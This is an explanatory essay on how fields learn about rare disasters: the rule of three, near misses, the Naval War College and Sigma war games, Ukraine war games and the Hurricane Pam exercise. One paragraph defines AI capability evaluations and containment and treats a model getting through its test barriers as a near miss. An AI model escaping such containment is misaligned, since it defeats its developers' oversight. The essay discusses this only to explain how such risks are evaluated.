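# Learning about dangerous AI capabilities without a catastrophe to learn from

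## How a field can learn from events that have not happened

Most of what people know about preventing disasters comes from studying past ones. Investigators study a crashed aircraft or a burnt-out factory, work out what failed, and change the design or the rules. This doesn't work for events that are very rare, or so destructive that nobody would accept even one in order to learn from it. Fields with this problem, such as military planning, have developed substitutes, including war games, emergency exercises, staged attacks, records of near misses and computer simulations. AI developers and governments now use similar methods to judge whether an AI model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether a model could escape the systems its developers test it in.

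Some of the older substitutes were used before a real war, storm, epidemic or accident, so anyone can compare what they showed with what then happened. These comparisons are easy to do badly, partly because of how memory works and partly for simple statistical reasons.

### What a clean record is worth

The obvious way to estimate the chance of a disaster is to count past disasters and divide by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. If the count is zero, the answer is zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Statisticians have a better answer. Suppose an event has the same unknown probability *p* in each of *n* trials, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of seeing no event at all is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and by convention statisticians draw the line at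 the value of *p* for which a clean record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If no events occur in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability per trial is about 3/*n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent, so the tester cannot rule out one failure in every 333 uses. Over a million uses, that rate would mean 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester needs three million trials without a failure. Fifty years without a catastrophe, counting each year as a trial, are consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 6 per cent.

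Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. It gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make some unobserved effects seem more frequent than they are. The count will also be zero if nobody checked for the side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long, before applying the formula.

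Airport data show how weak the bound can be. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) describes a month in which surveillance equipment tracked aircraft on the ground at four airports and no two aircraft collided on a taxiway. At John F. Kennedy Airport, the month included 148,883 interactions between aircraft. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one collision in about 50,000 interactions, or three collisions a month at Kennedy. Nobody believes the real rate is anywhere near that high, but that belief is based on other knowledge, not on the month's count.

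The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. If the maker has redesigned a machine since last year, a thousand trials of the old version without a failure are weak evidence about the new one. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of how organisations learn from the past, called the general difficulty of having few events to learn from the "paucity of experience" problem. They thought it worst where conditions change quickly, or where there are many dangers and each is very unlikely.

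Insurers face this problem whenever a customer wants cover for something new, and they respond by borrowing information from elsewhere. Markus Gesmann, co-founder of a firm that does research for insurers, gave examples at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). Lloyd's of London, the first to insure a car, treated it as a ship that navigated on land. When someone proposed insurance against mid-air collisions between airliners, none had yet occurred, and a simple statistical model gave a chance of about 14 per cent a year. Between 1955 and 2015 there were 11 such collisions with more than 100 deaths each, which Gesmann calculated as about 18 per cent a year. A rate of 14 per cent would produce eight or nine in sixty years on average, so 11 is well within chance variation.

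### Near-histories and hypothetical histories

Such an estimate treats a rare event as a number to calculate, but people can also try to understand the event in detail. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on rare events and organisational learning, compares these two approaches. The best-known work on the second is *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, in which March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked what organisations do when they have only one past case to learn from, or none.

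March and colleagues described two strategies for an organisation that has few events to learn from. It can experience those events more richly, or it can simulate experience that it has not had. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) applies the first strategy to aviation, where accidents are now so rare that airlines would seldom learn anything if they learned only from accidents. It recommends treating each accident, incident or hazard as a detailed story instead of a single data point.

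Simulated experience comes from near-histories, which are events that almost happened, and hypothetical histories, which are events that could have happened and that someone has to imagine. The case for using them is that the observed outcome is only one of those that were possible. When two aircraft pass very close to each other and both land safely, a slightly different wind or a pilot looking up a second later could have led to a collision. An airline that records only outcomes will log two safe arrivals and lose most of what it could have learned. A US National Academy of Engineering committee took up the idea in *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), using March and colleagues' phrase "small histories" for these fragments of an accident. The committee thought them especially valuable to organisations that had never had a major accident.

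Levitt and March pointed out another advantage of imagined events. After a real disaster, the people involved fight over responsibility and liability, which makes it harder to work out what happened. Nobody is liable for a hypothetical accident, so people can interpret it more freely. But imagined events also introduce a new kind of error. Whoever writes the scenario decides what is plausible, and a mistake at that stage affects everything that follows. Levitt and March also warned about borrowed experience. If ten agencies all rehearse a scenario that one consultant wrote, each may feel that the other nine confirm it, even though all ten are relying on the same source.

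March and colleagues cautioned that their methods "are not guaranteed to lead to consistent agreement on interpretations, valid knowledge" or better performance. One difficulty is that learning from rare events has to be both valid and reliable, and it can be one without the other. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* (Rerup and Zbaracki, 2021) defines validity as the extent to which people can use what they have learned to understand, predict and control events, and reliability as the extent to which an understanding is public, stable and shared. A whole organisation can share a false account of its last close call while an engineer with the correct account persuades nobody. Rerup and Zbaracki add that earlier models left out conflict and politics, which is a serious omission when the lesson would cost a department money.

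Near-histories are also ambiguous, because the same close call can be taken as proof that the safeguards work or as evidence that they nearly failed. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. In *The lessons we (don't) learn*, Morris and Moore (2000) studied reports that experienced pilots filed after dangerous incidents, and ran laboratory experiments with college students on a flight simulator. They found that people learned more when they thought about what they themselves could have done better, and less when they were accountable to superiors.

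### The methods and what each can yield

The methods produce different kinds of knowledge. Some can prove that something is possible, some can estimate its consequences, some can measure how often it happens, and some mainly give people practice. Many disputes about whether a method "worked" arise because people expect a kind of knowledge that the method doesn't produce.

In a *war game*, people make decisions for opposing sides in a simulated conflict, and rules or umpires decide the results. Armed forces use such games to consider possible outcomes before a battle. An April 2026 article in War Room, a US Army War College publication, compares this to historians asking what might have been. A player who finds a way round a defence shows that a thinking opponent could find it too, at least if the rules are realistic. But a game is a single run with one set of players, so it is poor evidence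 of how often the same thing would happen.

In a *simulated conflict*, computer programs or AI models replace the human players, so it can be run many times. Fagan and colleagues, whose 2024 book on counterfactual military history is reviewed in *Bookshelf 25-1* (rockymountainnavy, 2025), compare some of their computer simulations to playing a simple war game thousands or millions of times. The runs show how often an outcome occurs in the model, which may differ from how often it would occur in a real conflict. More runs reduce the error from chance but don't correct wrong assumptions in the model.

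An *exercise* is a rehearsal in which officials work through an invented emergency, at a table or in the field. It mainly gives them practice, through which they learn whom to call and find gaps in their plans. Its designers can also estimate the scenario's consequences, as they did for the death toll in the 2004 Hurricane Pam exercise in Louisiana. Because the organisers choose the scenario, it gives no information about how likely such an emergency is.

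A *red team* is a group that acts as an adversary to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. One success proves that a weakness exists, but failed attempts prove much less. By the rule of three, ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as about 30 per cent (the exact figure is 26). A red team can measure a rate by repeating its attempts many times at randomly chosen places, though that rate depends on the team's skill and on how closely its methods resemble a real attacker's.

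A *near miss* is an event that could have become an accident but did not, and a *precursor* is a near miss that forms part of a known chain of failures leading to a disaster. Definitions of a precursor vary. The National Academy of Engineering's committee included any condition, event or sequence that precedes and leads up to an accident, whereas *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) limited the term to events that must occur for the accident to happen. Near misses are the best source of rates because they are much more common than accidents. In a month with no collisions on Kennedy airport's taxiways, equipment recorded eight occasions on which aircraft were within three seconds of a possible collision. An airport can track that count over time. Estimating an accident rate from it also requires the probability that a near miss becomes an accident, and nuclear engineers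 developed a method for this calculation.

How people collect near misses affects what they can learn from them. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, compared automatic surveillance with voluntary reports from pilots. Surveillance gives trustworthy counts but little information about causes. Voluntary reports give much more information about causes, including the distraction of drinking coffee in the cockpit, but their number varies with the incentives to report. Dangerous events can also go unreported because of how errors are defined. Controllers did not report one near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York because it did not technically fit the definition of an operational error. The engineering committee described the same problem as choosing a reporting threshold low enough to capture unexpected events but high enough to avoid swamping analysts with false alarms.

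A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI model can do, usually at its best and with its safeguards removed. Like a red team, it can prove that something is possible, but a failed test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a more skilful tester might have got more out of it. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise use, so measuring it requires a comparison group that works without the model. *Containment* means the technical barriers that keep a model under test from reaching outside systems. If a model gets through them and does no lasting harm, the event is a near miss.

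### Four questions to ask afterwards

Once a real event has occurred, people tend to ask whether somebody predicted it. That runs several things together. It is more useful to ask four questions:

1. Did the method anticipate the kind of event?
2. Did it anticipate the path, meaning the steps by which the event came about?
3. Did it anticipate the size of the event, or its probability?
4. Did anyone act on the finding?

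Tamuz describes a case that shows how the answers can differ. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that the US space agency NASA runs for pilots and other aviation staff, received reports of skilled pilots almost losing control in the turbulent air behind a Boeing 757, even though they had been following at the prescribed distance. Analysts noticed the pattern, so the scheme had identified the kind of event and the important part of the path, which was that obeying the spacing rule was not enough. It could not establish a rate, because the reports were voluntary. The findings did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, who took no corrective action until after several accidents attributed to wake turbulence.

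The estimate for mid-air collisions was nearly the opposite. It gave close to the right probability but did not describe how two airliners would come to collide. People can also fail to act on a warning even when they are the ones who stand to lose money. At the workshop where Gesmann spoke, the moderator, Michele Wucker, recalled that the catastrophe modeller Karen Clark had told insurers of the huge risk of a major hurricane in Florida. They ignored her until Hurricane Andrew, and then changed how the whole industry modelled catastrophes.

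### Why the score is hard to keep

Even with the questions separated, a collection of striking cases can mislead, because people remember the matches and forget the misses. Suppose governments hold 100 exercises, and each has a 5 per cent chance of resembling some later event by luck alone. About five will match, and the chance of at least one match is over 99 per cent. The organisers of a matching exercise will seem to have foreseen the event, even though they had no skill. To show skill, one needs the total number of exercises and some idea of how often luck produces a match. Ten matches out of 100 would deserve attention, because luck would produce at least that many less than 3 per cent of the time, but ten out of an unknown total would be very weak evidence. Gesmann's collision estimate has this problem because he did not present it alongside the similar estimates that turned out badly.

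This *hindsight selection* is related to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once an accident has happened, that anyone watching beforehand should have seen it as likely or even inevitable. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, remarks that both experts and laypeople can identify the precursors of the Challenger disaster or the Three Mile Island accident now that they know the outcome. An engineer at the time had the same signals, but they were mixed in with many others that were not followed by an accident.

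Loose wording makes a match even more likely to happen by chance. A scenario about "serious disruption at a major port" would fit a strike, a storm, a fire, a cyberattack or a ship stuck across the entrance. If each of those five has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given decade, independently of the others, the scenario has a 41 per cent chance of coming true. A scenario in which a fire starts in a particular warehouse and spreads because the hydrants are dry is very unlikely to come true by chance, so a match on the path is stronger evidence than a match on the kind of event. A fair scorer checks which outcomes would have counted as a miss under the document as it stood before the event, and gives no credit for a match if none would have.

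When people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, they can also remove the evidence that the warning was right. In a speech that the National Academy of Engineering committee summarised, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell gave examples of precursors that people ignored before a catastrophe, and of others that people recognised, where disasters "may have been avoided". The word "may" is necessary because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had ignored those precursors too.

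Counting disasters can greatly understate how many warnings were right. Suppose there are 20 warnings, of which ten concern real dangers. Officials act on half of the real dangers and half of the false ones, and their action always works. The other five real dangers become disasters, so only a quarter of the warnings appear to have been right, when in fact half were. If officials got better at telling real dangers from false ones and acted on nine of the ten real ones, only one disaster would follow, and just one warning in twenty would appear to have been right. Officials who acted on a false warning can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit their action for the lack of a disaster.

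Acting on a warning can make it harder to check whether the warning was right, and how much harder depends on the hazard. Evacuating a city does not change a hurricane's path, so people can still check a forecast of where the water would go. If a homeowner installs a better lock and no burglary follows, the owner will never know whether the lock sent a burglar to another house or nobody was planning to break in. For dangers like burglary, the clearest evidence usually comes from places that received the same warning and did nothing, so ignored warnings will be over-represented among the warnings that anyone can check.

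## War games before the wars in Vietnam and Ukraine

The best-known claim that people foresaw a war by gaming it comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In *An Address to Naval War College*, Nimitz (1960) said that people at the college had gamed a war with Japan so often and in so many ways that nothing in the real war came as a surprise. He allowed one exception, which the magazine Sea History (2020) quotes as "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics", meaning attacks by Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed their planes into ships.

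This is one man's memory of what surprised him, and he had been a student at the college in 1922–23. Sea History says he was playing to his audience. Hot Air's *The games the Marine Corps plays* (2023), an opinion article by a university teacher of war-gaming, lists several other surprises: American torpedoes did not work properly, Japanese pilots and aircraft were better than American ones, and US commanders still had much to learn about landing troops from the sea.

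The torpedoes show how a game can miss something basic. Officers moved model ships across a tiled floor in turns that each represented three minutes, and umpires worked out the damage from printed tables. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, writes that the rules contained the latest estimates of what each side could do. If those estimates assumed that torpedoes would explode when they hit, players couldn't discover from the game that they wouldn't.

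Records survive of 136 campaign games played between the world wars, and Japan was the enemy in 127 of them. The college had assumed a war with Japan from the start, so it doesn't deserve credit for predicting one. With so many versions of the same war, some were bound to resemble the real war, but others did not. Students rehearsed a major battleship battle that never took place, and in the games about single battles they fought Britain slightly more often than Japan (52 games to 49).

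The games were more accurate about the course of the war. In the early versions, the US battle fleet crossed the Pacific in one rush to relieve the Philippines, then an American territory. In a 1923 game, 15 of the largest warships were still in action at the end of the crossing, but in 1933 only seven battleships came through undamaged. Many players then called the rush unfeasible, and by 1935 students were advancing from one island group to the next and building a base on the way. The naval historian Norman Friedman, in another essay for the Hoover Institution, writes that an evaluator's comments on the 1933 game led the head of the navy to revise the plan for a Pacific war. The navy carried out the revised plan in 1943–45.

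So somebody did act on a game, but this makes Nimitz's claim less impressive as a forecast. Much of what happens in a war is decided by one's own side. If a fleet follows a plan that its officers rehearsed as students, they will find their own side's actions familiar, even if they knew little about what the enemy would do.

Schneider calls Nimitz's remark part of a "myth" and thinks the games mattered because they trained a generation of officers. Jon Scott Logel, who teaches at the college, argues in a third essay for the Hoover Institution that the games' value lay in giving officers "habits of mind" for deciding under uncertainty, rather than in prediction. He quotes a speech that Nimitz gave at the college on 2 December 1941, five days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In it, Nimitz made a smaller and more believable claim than he did after the war, that the college had "strengthened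 and regularized" its graduates' reasoning.

In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) looked back at a sample of declassified games, from the British War Office's rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. Curry still considers such games invaluable, but thinks people place too much confidence in the games' ability to predict.

### The Sigma games

Officers at Newport often had years to absorb what they learned, but the Sigma games of the 1960s concerned a decision the players' own government was about to make.

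In early 1964 the United States was supporting South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam, and the South was losing. Some officials wanted to bomb the North until it called the insurgents off. Walt Rostow, the head of policy planning at the State Department, thought a credible threat of bombing might be enough, because the North's leader, Ho Chi Minh, now had industry to lose.

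The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran ten Sigma games about Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967. Jacob Ganz, who wrote his master's thesis on the games, explained how they worked in *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion. A blue team made decisions for the United States and South Vietnam, and a red team for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong. The April 1964 game had a third team for China. Each team read a description of the crisis and wrote down its military and political moves. A control team of experts decided the results, wrote the next stage of the crisis and sent it to the teams. A game usually covered two to four months of imagined time.

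The archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) lists two moves over four days in April, about 15 players on each team, and "free adjudication", meaning the control team used its own judgement instead of fixed rules. The CIA officer Harold Ford, who was there, writes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that the players were mostly of middle rank, from lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, and that the blue team included "some true believers in victory through airpower".

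The blue team bombed the North heavily, but North Vietnam kept increasing its military pressure in the South. By the end, the Americans could either expand the war, at the risk of bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, came on the last day to discuss the outcome and angrily claimed that someone had rigged the game.

The Pentagon played a new version in September 1964 with much more senior officials, and it went no better. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), a Los Angeles Times article, reports the recollections of Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a study of the same question. In the game, North Vietnam "counterescalated by pouring more troops into the south", and at the end the US team was still bombing while South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

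### How the Sigma games compare with the war

The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam on 2 March 1965. The North did not give in, and it sent whole army units into the South. By the end of 1967, the United States had about 500,000 troops in Vietnam and faced large protests at home. It eventually withdrew, and Saigon, the southern capital, fell in 1975.

Ganz listed some close matches between the games and the war. In the games, the bombing started in early spring 1965, US marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before they really did, and the United States ended up sending more than 500,000 troops. The dates are limited evidence of foresight because they concern US actions that some of the players were helping to plan. Ford reports that officials at a White House meeting on 7 September 1964 had already agreed that air attacks would probably have to begin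 "early in the new year".

The enemy's reaction is a better test, since no American official could decide it. The games were right about both the kind of event and how it unfolded. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found much the same result in the reports from other years. As early as 1962 the red team said its aim was "to win even though it might take years", whereas the blue team seemed to want only to avoid losing.

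Part of that insight came from outside the games. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, had interviewed about 145 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors and concluded that they were highly motivated and saw the Americans as new colonialists. Schneider told the Hoover panel that several officials who had commissioned this study or heard its findings also played on the red team. She thought the study influenced how the control team judged the effects of bombing.

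LeMay therefore had a point about the method, even though the umpires turned out to be right. Under free adjudication, bombing fails if the umpires think it would fail. These umpires were right because they understood the enemy, and a group of officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA had reached the same conclusion in March 1964 without playing a game. The game's contribution was to make people who believed in bombing follow their own plan, move by move, to a result they disliked. The agreement among the ten games is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one organisation ran them all with players from the same few departments.

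The historian Mark Moyar raised another objection on the panel. The American teams mostly tried gradual pressure, bombing a little and threatening more, whereas the heads of the armed services wanted to attack with heavy force from the start. (Schneider said American players still like such gradual strategies, including in games about AI.) Moyar thinks the closest thing to a test of heavy bombing came in 1972, when the United States bombed North Vietnam with full force and the North finally agreed to a peace.

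He is right that the games provide little evidence about an all-out attack. Schneider and Ganz quote the director of a 1964 game, who wrote that North Vietnam "could absorb any quantity of punishment", but the director was referring to what South Vietnam could then deliver with aircraft and commando raids, which was far less than the US Air Force could. But 1972 is also a poor test, because the United States was by then improving its relations with China and withdrawing its own troops, which gave North Vietnam other reasons to sign. South Vietnam also survived the agreement by little more than two years.

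The games' record on public opinion is mixed. Hoover's account credits them with foreseeing massive protests. Yet two CIA officers who played in April 1964 complained to their director right afterwards that the games had "seriously underestimated" the influence of Congress and the public. In 1966 the control team made a similar complaint about that year's American players. The people watching the American team seem to have foreseen the trouble at home better than the team itself, and a summary that gives only "the game's prediction" leaves out this difference.

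### Why the bombing went ahead

Some officials did take the games seriously. George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was contemplating air attacks "in the face of a recently played war game" that had shown they would be ineffective. Schneider and Ganz report that the games also lowered CIA director John McCone's confidence. But the games showed one plan failing, not which other plan would succeed, and the two men drew different conclusions. Ball argued against escalation, while Ford's account has McCone arguing that if the United States bombed at all, it should do so suddenly and on a large scale.

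Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Lyndon Johnson. McNamara, LeMay and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, all criticised the games, Bundy because he thought they were too pessimistic. The president may therefore never have seen the results. I doubt that this explains much, since the CIA and other agencies were sending policymakers similar warnings by other routes, and Robert Johnson had assurances that people at the highest levels had read his study.

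Schneider's leading hypothesis is that the games kept critics busy. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother, later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. Johnson faced an election that November and wanted Vietnam out of the newspapers. The hypothesis would explain why the Pentagon kept inviting such senior people to games whose results it did not use, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

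Robert Johnson gave a simpler reason. Policymakers "felt that they had no alternative", because they expected a negotiated settlement to end in an early communist takeover, and his own committee could not suggest another strategy that would prevent one. Moyar similarly argues that President Johnson expected a long and bloody war but thought that losing South Vietnam would cost the United States most of East Asia. If so, the president could have accepted everything in the Sigma reports and still have gone to war. He would have needed to change his belief about the rest of Asia, which the games did not test. The CIA's Board of National Estimates questioned that belief in June 1964, but only when the president asked, about ten weeks after the government had written it into formal policy.

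The following summer's game came too late to matter. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) covers the game, which ran from 26 to 30 July 1965. Johnson announced on 28 July, while it was still under way, that he was sending more troops. Senior officials' discussion of the results, planned to last a few hours, shrank to 30 minutes.

### Two views of the Russian army

Marine Corps University, which educates US Marine officers, held a four-day war game about a Russian invasion of Ukraine in the two weeks before the real invasion of 24 February 2022. In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) compared the game with the first five days of fighting. One of them had run the game, and the other two had played the opposing sides.

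| | In the game | In the first five days of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv | One Russian army passed north of the city while another approached its outskirts | Russian forces appeared to be attempting the same |
| Crimea | The fastest Russian advance, towards Kherson and the river Dnieper | Also the fastest advance, though part of it turned towards Mariupol |
| Kyiv | Russian forces attacked from the north on both sides of the Dnieper | The same, with a harder push west of the river |
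| Opening strikes | All aimed at the air force and air defences, before the main ground attack | A similar number on the first day, but against many kinds of target and at the same time as the ground attack |
| Ukraine's air force | Virtually wiped out by day three | Still flying more than 30 sorties a day |

The lines of advance are the most visible match between the game and the invasion, and perhaps the least surprising, because Russia had already massed its troops around the border and geography limits where an army can go. The southern Dnieper, for example, has just two bridges. The Russian players' reasoning is more impressive. They used only a fraction of their available firepower and spared Ukraine's regional headquarters, so that commanders could still pass on an order to surrender if the government collapsed. The real army also showed restraint, which surprised the many Western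 observers who had expected a much heavier bombardment.

The error about the air force was serious because much of the rest of the game depended on it. Once the Ukrainian aircraft were gone, the Russian players could advance with strong air support and no opposition in the air, an advantage the real Russian army never had.

Lacey and colleagues also judged the game generously. They noted that players had at least "discussed" the two main ways the war differed from the game's ground campaign, which is too loose a match to count. They wrote that nobody involved had been much surprised by events. They also expected the Russian army to learn from its early mistakes and renew its advance, but a month later it had withdrawn from around Kyiv.

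RAND had been running games about Russia for much longer, mostly about whether NATO could defend Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In mid-2022, a group of RAND researchers met to discuss why the Russian army had done so much better in their games than it was doing in Ukraine. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) summarises their conclusions.

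Some of the difference came from the scenario. In the Baltic games, Russian ground forces greatly outnumbered the defenders. The designers also assumed that Russia would prepare seriously for a war against NATO, whereas in 2022 it expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse and was not ready for a hard fight. We can learn little about the quality of RAND's work from this part of the difference, because the games were about a different war.

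The rest is harder to excuse. Russian troops were less well trained and equipped than RAND's researchers had expected, and they ran into supply problems almost at once. They could not repeat on a large scale what they had done on a small scale in Syria and eastern Ukraine. Those weaknesses would have mattered in the Baltic states too, and Gentile and colleagues say the supply problems raise doubts about whether Russia could have sustained a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals. They also warn against overcorrecting, since Russia may not make the same assumptions about its enemy in its next war.

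### The second Ukraine game

In the war's second month, the Marine Corps University team resumed its game with a month of real fighting to draw on. The team made each turn represent three months instead of one day so that the players could cover a year. The Modern War Institute (2022), a research centre at the US Military Academy, published the results.

The organisers had planned to study resistance in a Ukraine under Russian occupation, because they assumed Russia would gradually wear the defenders down. As the players tried out possible summer campaigns, they found that Russia no longer had the strength to do this. The player acting as President Vladimir Putin overruled his generals and ordered an attack on Odesa, which stalled. All the teams eventually predicted an indefinite stalemate unless the two sides negotiated. Playing the game was useful because it corrected the organisers' initial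 assumption.

The war game was wrong about Ukraine's ability to attack. In the game, Ukraine could retake lost territory only through a local counter-attack near Kyiv. But in September 2022 Ukrainian forces recaptured most of the occupied part of the Kharkiv region within weeks, and in November they regained the city of Kherson. The stalemate came only after Ukraine's 2023 offensive had gained little ground. The published account is also hard to score, because its prediction of stalemate is followed by statements that a rapid Ukrainian collapse "cannot be ruled out" and that it may be time to discuss a clear Ukrainian victory.

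The team took a report that Ukraine had about 50 armed drones on patrol and assumed that one in ten would destroy a vehicle each day, which gives five vehicles a day, 150 a month and 1,350 over nine months. A rate of one in five would double the total to 2,700. The team thought its figure was probably too low. The choice of rate mattered because vehicle losses halted the Russian offensives in the game.

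### What players can discover

Players in all these games did best on questions they could argue about. They identified options, such as crossing the Pacific island by island, and the difficulties that distance and rivers would cause. They were also good at working out an opponent's reasoning, because the person playing the enemy had to choose a plan and justify it.

The games did worst on matters that the designers had settled before play began, such as an army's competence. The rules need a value for how well a unit fights, and there is little evidence for it in peacetime. Russian plans and equipment were easier to study than Russian training and supply. Lacey and colleagues acknowledge that morale was similarly hard to account for, including the effect of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's courage on Ukraine's will to fight. A war's duration is also hard to represent because players have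 limited time. In the February game, the Russian side wanted more days of air strikes before its ground attack but cut them short because time was running out.

The Sigma games are an exception, since they were right about the enemy's morale and about a long war. Their players could learn from an insurgency already under way and from the earlier defeat of the French. The second Ukraine game likewise started with a month's evidence that Ukrainians would fight. This suggests that players can work out the consequences of high morale once somebody has observed it. A game can't show that morale is high in the first place, or that a torpedo is faulty.

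### Whether a game should predict at all

Many war-gamers say that prediction was never the aim. At the time of the Sigma panel, Schneider warned against judging a game by whether it predicted the future correctly (Hoover Institution, 2024). She sees games as a way to understand uncertainty and the beliefs people bring to a decision. Logel thinks a series of games can reveal "paths to failure and paths to success". He also cites Peter Perla, who wrote a 1986 guide to naval war-gaming and thought games were of little use for proving or disproving a tactical theory with numbers.

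William Owen takes a harder line in *Concerns about Professional Wargames*, pointing out that the results can affect large budgets and people's lives, so "being wrong matters". Lacey and colleagues are in between. They urged great care in using games to predict, but after their first game they had enough confidence in the method to try forecasting a whole year.

If war games predict nothing, it is hard to fault Johnson's advisers for ignoring the Sigma games. Ball used one of the games as a forecast when he told Rusk that it had demonstrated the ineffectiveness of bombing. He could properly have claimed only that, if the United States bombed gradually, North Vietnam had a response that would defeat the plan, and that informed people thought it would choose that response. This is still a prediction, but someone who disputes it can examine it. LeMay could have asked which of the umpires' assumptions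 made the bombing fail, and what evidence they had for each. Gentile and colleagues ask game designers to make that possible by explaining their assumptions, and why they matter, to everyone who will use the results.

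## The Hurricane Pam exercise and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, about 300 officials met for eight days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for an emergency exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which they planned for a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. The exercise's designers had put most of their assumptions into numbers, so it is fairly easy to check which ones were wrong.

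Much of New Orleans lies below sea level behind levees, banks and walls that keep water out but also trap any that gets over them. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed straight for the city and turned away at the last moment. After this near miss, Louisiana's emergency planners asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan. They first applied in August 2000 and got the money for the exercise in March 2004. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on Katrina, describes the delays. The exercise deserves little credit for foreseeing this kind of disaster, because its planners chose one they had feared for years.

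### How the exercise worked

Officials normally write a plan and then hold an exercise to test it. Louisiana's planners had too little time for that, so the participants wrote the plan during the exercise. Sean Fontenot, then the state's chief planner, wanted a slow hurricane of Category 3, the middle of a five-step scale of wind strength, to show that a catastrophe did not require the strongest kind of storm. The National Weather Service worked out its track. Fontenot's account appears in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the transcript of a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing on the exercise.

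A contractor called IEM then had 53 days to calculate what such a storm would do in each of 13 parishes, Louisiana's equivalent of counties. It estimated how many people would lose their homes, need rescue or die. Parish officials reviewed some of the figures in advance, because the designers feared that participants would otherwise spend the week disputing them. At the exercise, groups of officials each took one topic, such as rescue, shelter or medical care, and wrote a plan to deal with the effects IEM had estimated. IEM turned their notes into a 120-page draft by 6 August.

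### The projections and the results

*Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006), a written statement to the committee by IEM's president, compared the projections with Katrina's effects. Beriwal had an interest in showing a close match, since FEMA had paid her company for the work and she was urging senators to support similar planning elsewhere. She also chose which projections to list. Her figures for Katrina were provisional, so the last column of the table gives later ones from *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown), which the National Hurricane Center last revised in 2023.

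| | Hurricane Pam | Katrina, as Beriwal reported it in January 2006 | Katrina, current official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches | Mostly 8–10 inches in south-eastern Louisiana, up to 12 in a small area |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10–20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas | About 80% of the city, up to about 20 feet deep |
| People in public shelters before landfall | Over 55,000 | About 60,000 | – |
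| Displaced residents | Over 1.1 million in Louisiana | 1 million on the Gulf Coast, most of them from Louisiana | – |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons in Louisiana | – |
| Damage | $40 billion to buildings in Louisiana | $80 billion in all | $125 billion in all states (2005 dollars) |
| Evacuated before landfall | 36% | 80–90% | Unclear |
| Deaths | 61,290 | About 1,100 in Louisiana, with over 3,000 people missing | 1,392 in all states |

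Some of these rows are weak evidence of the team's skill. The designers added 20 inches of rain because they wanted catastrophic conditions, and Beriwal told the hearing that they also wanted 10 to 20 feet of water in the city. The rain and flood depth were therefore partly choices, and the actual rain was about half as heavy. The damage figures also cover different areas and kinds of loss.

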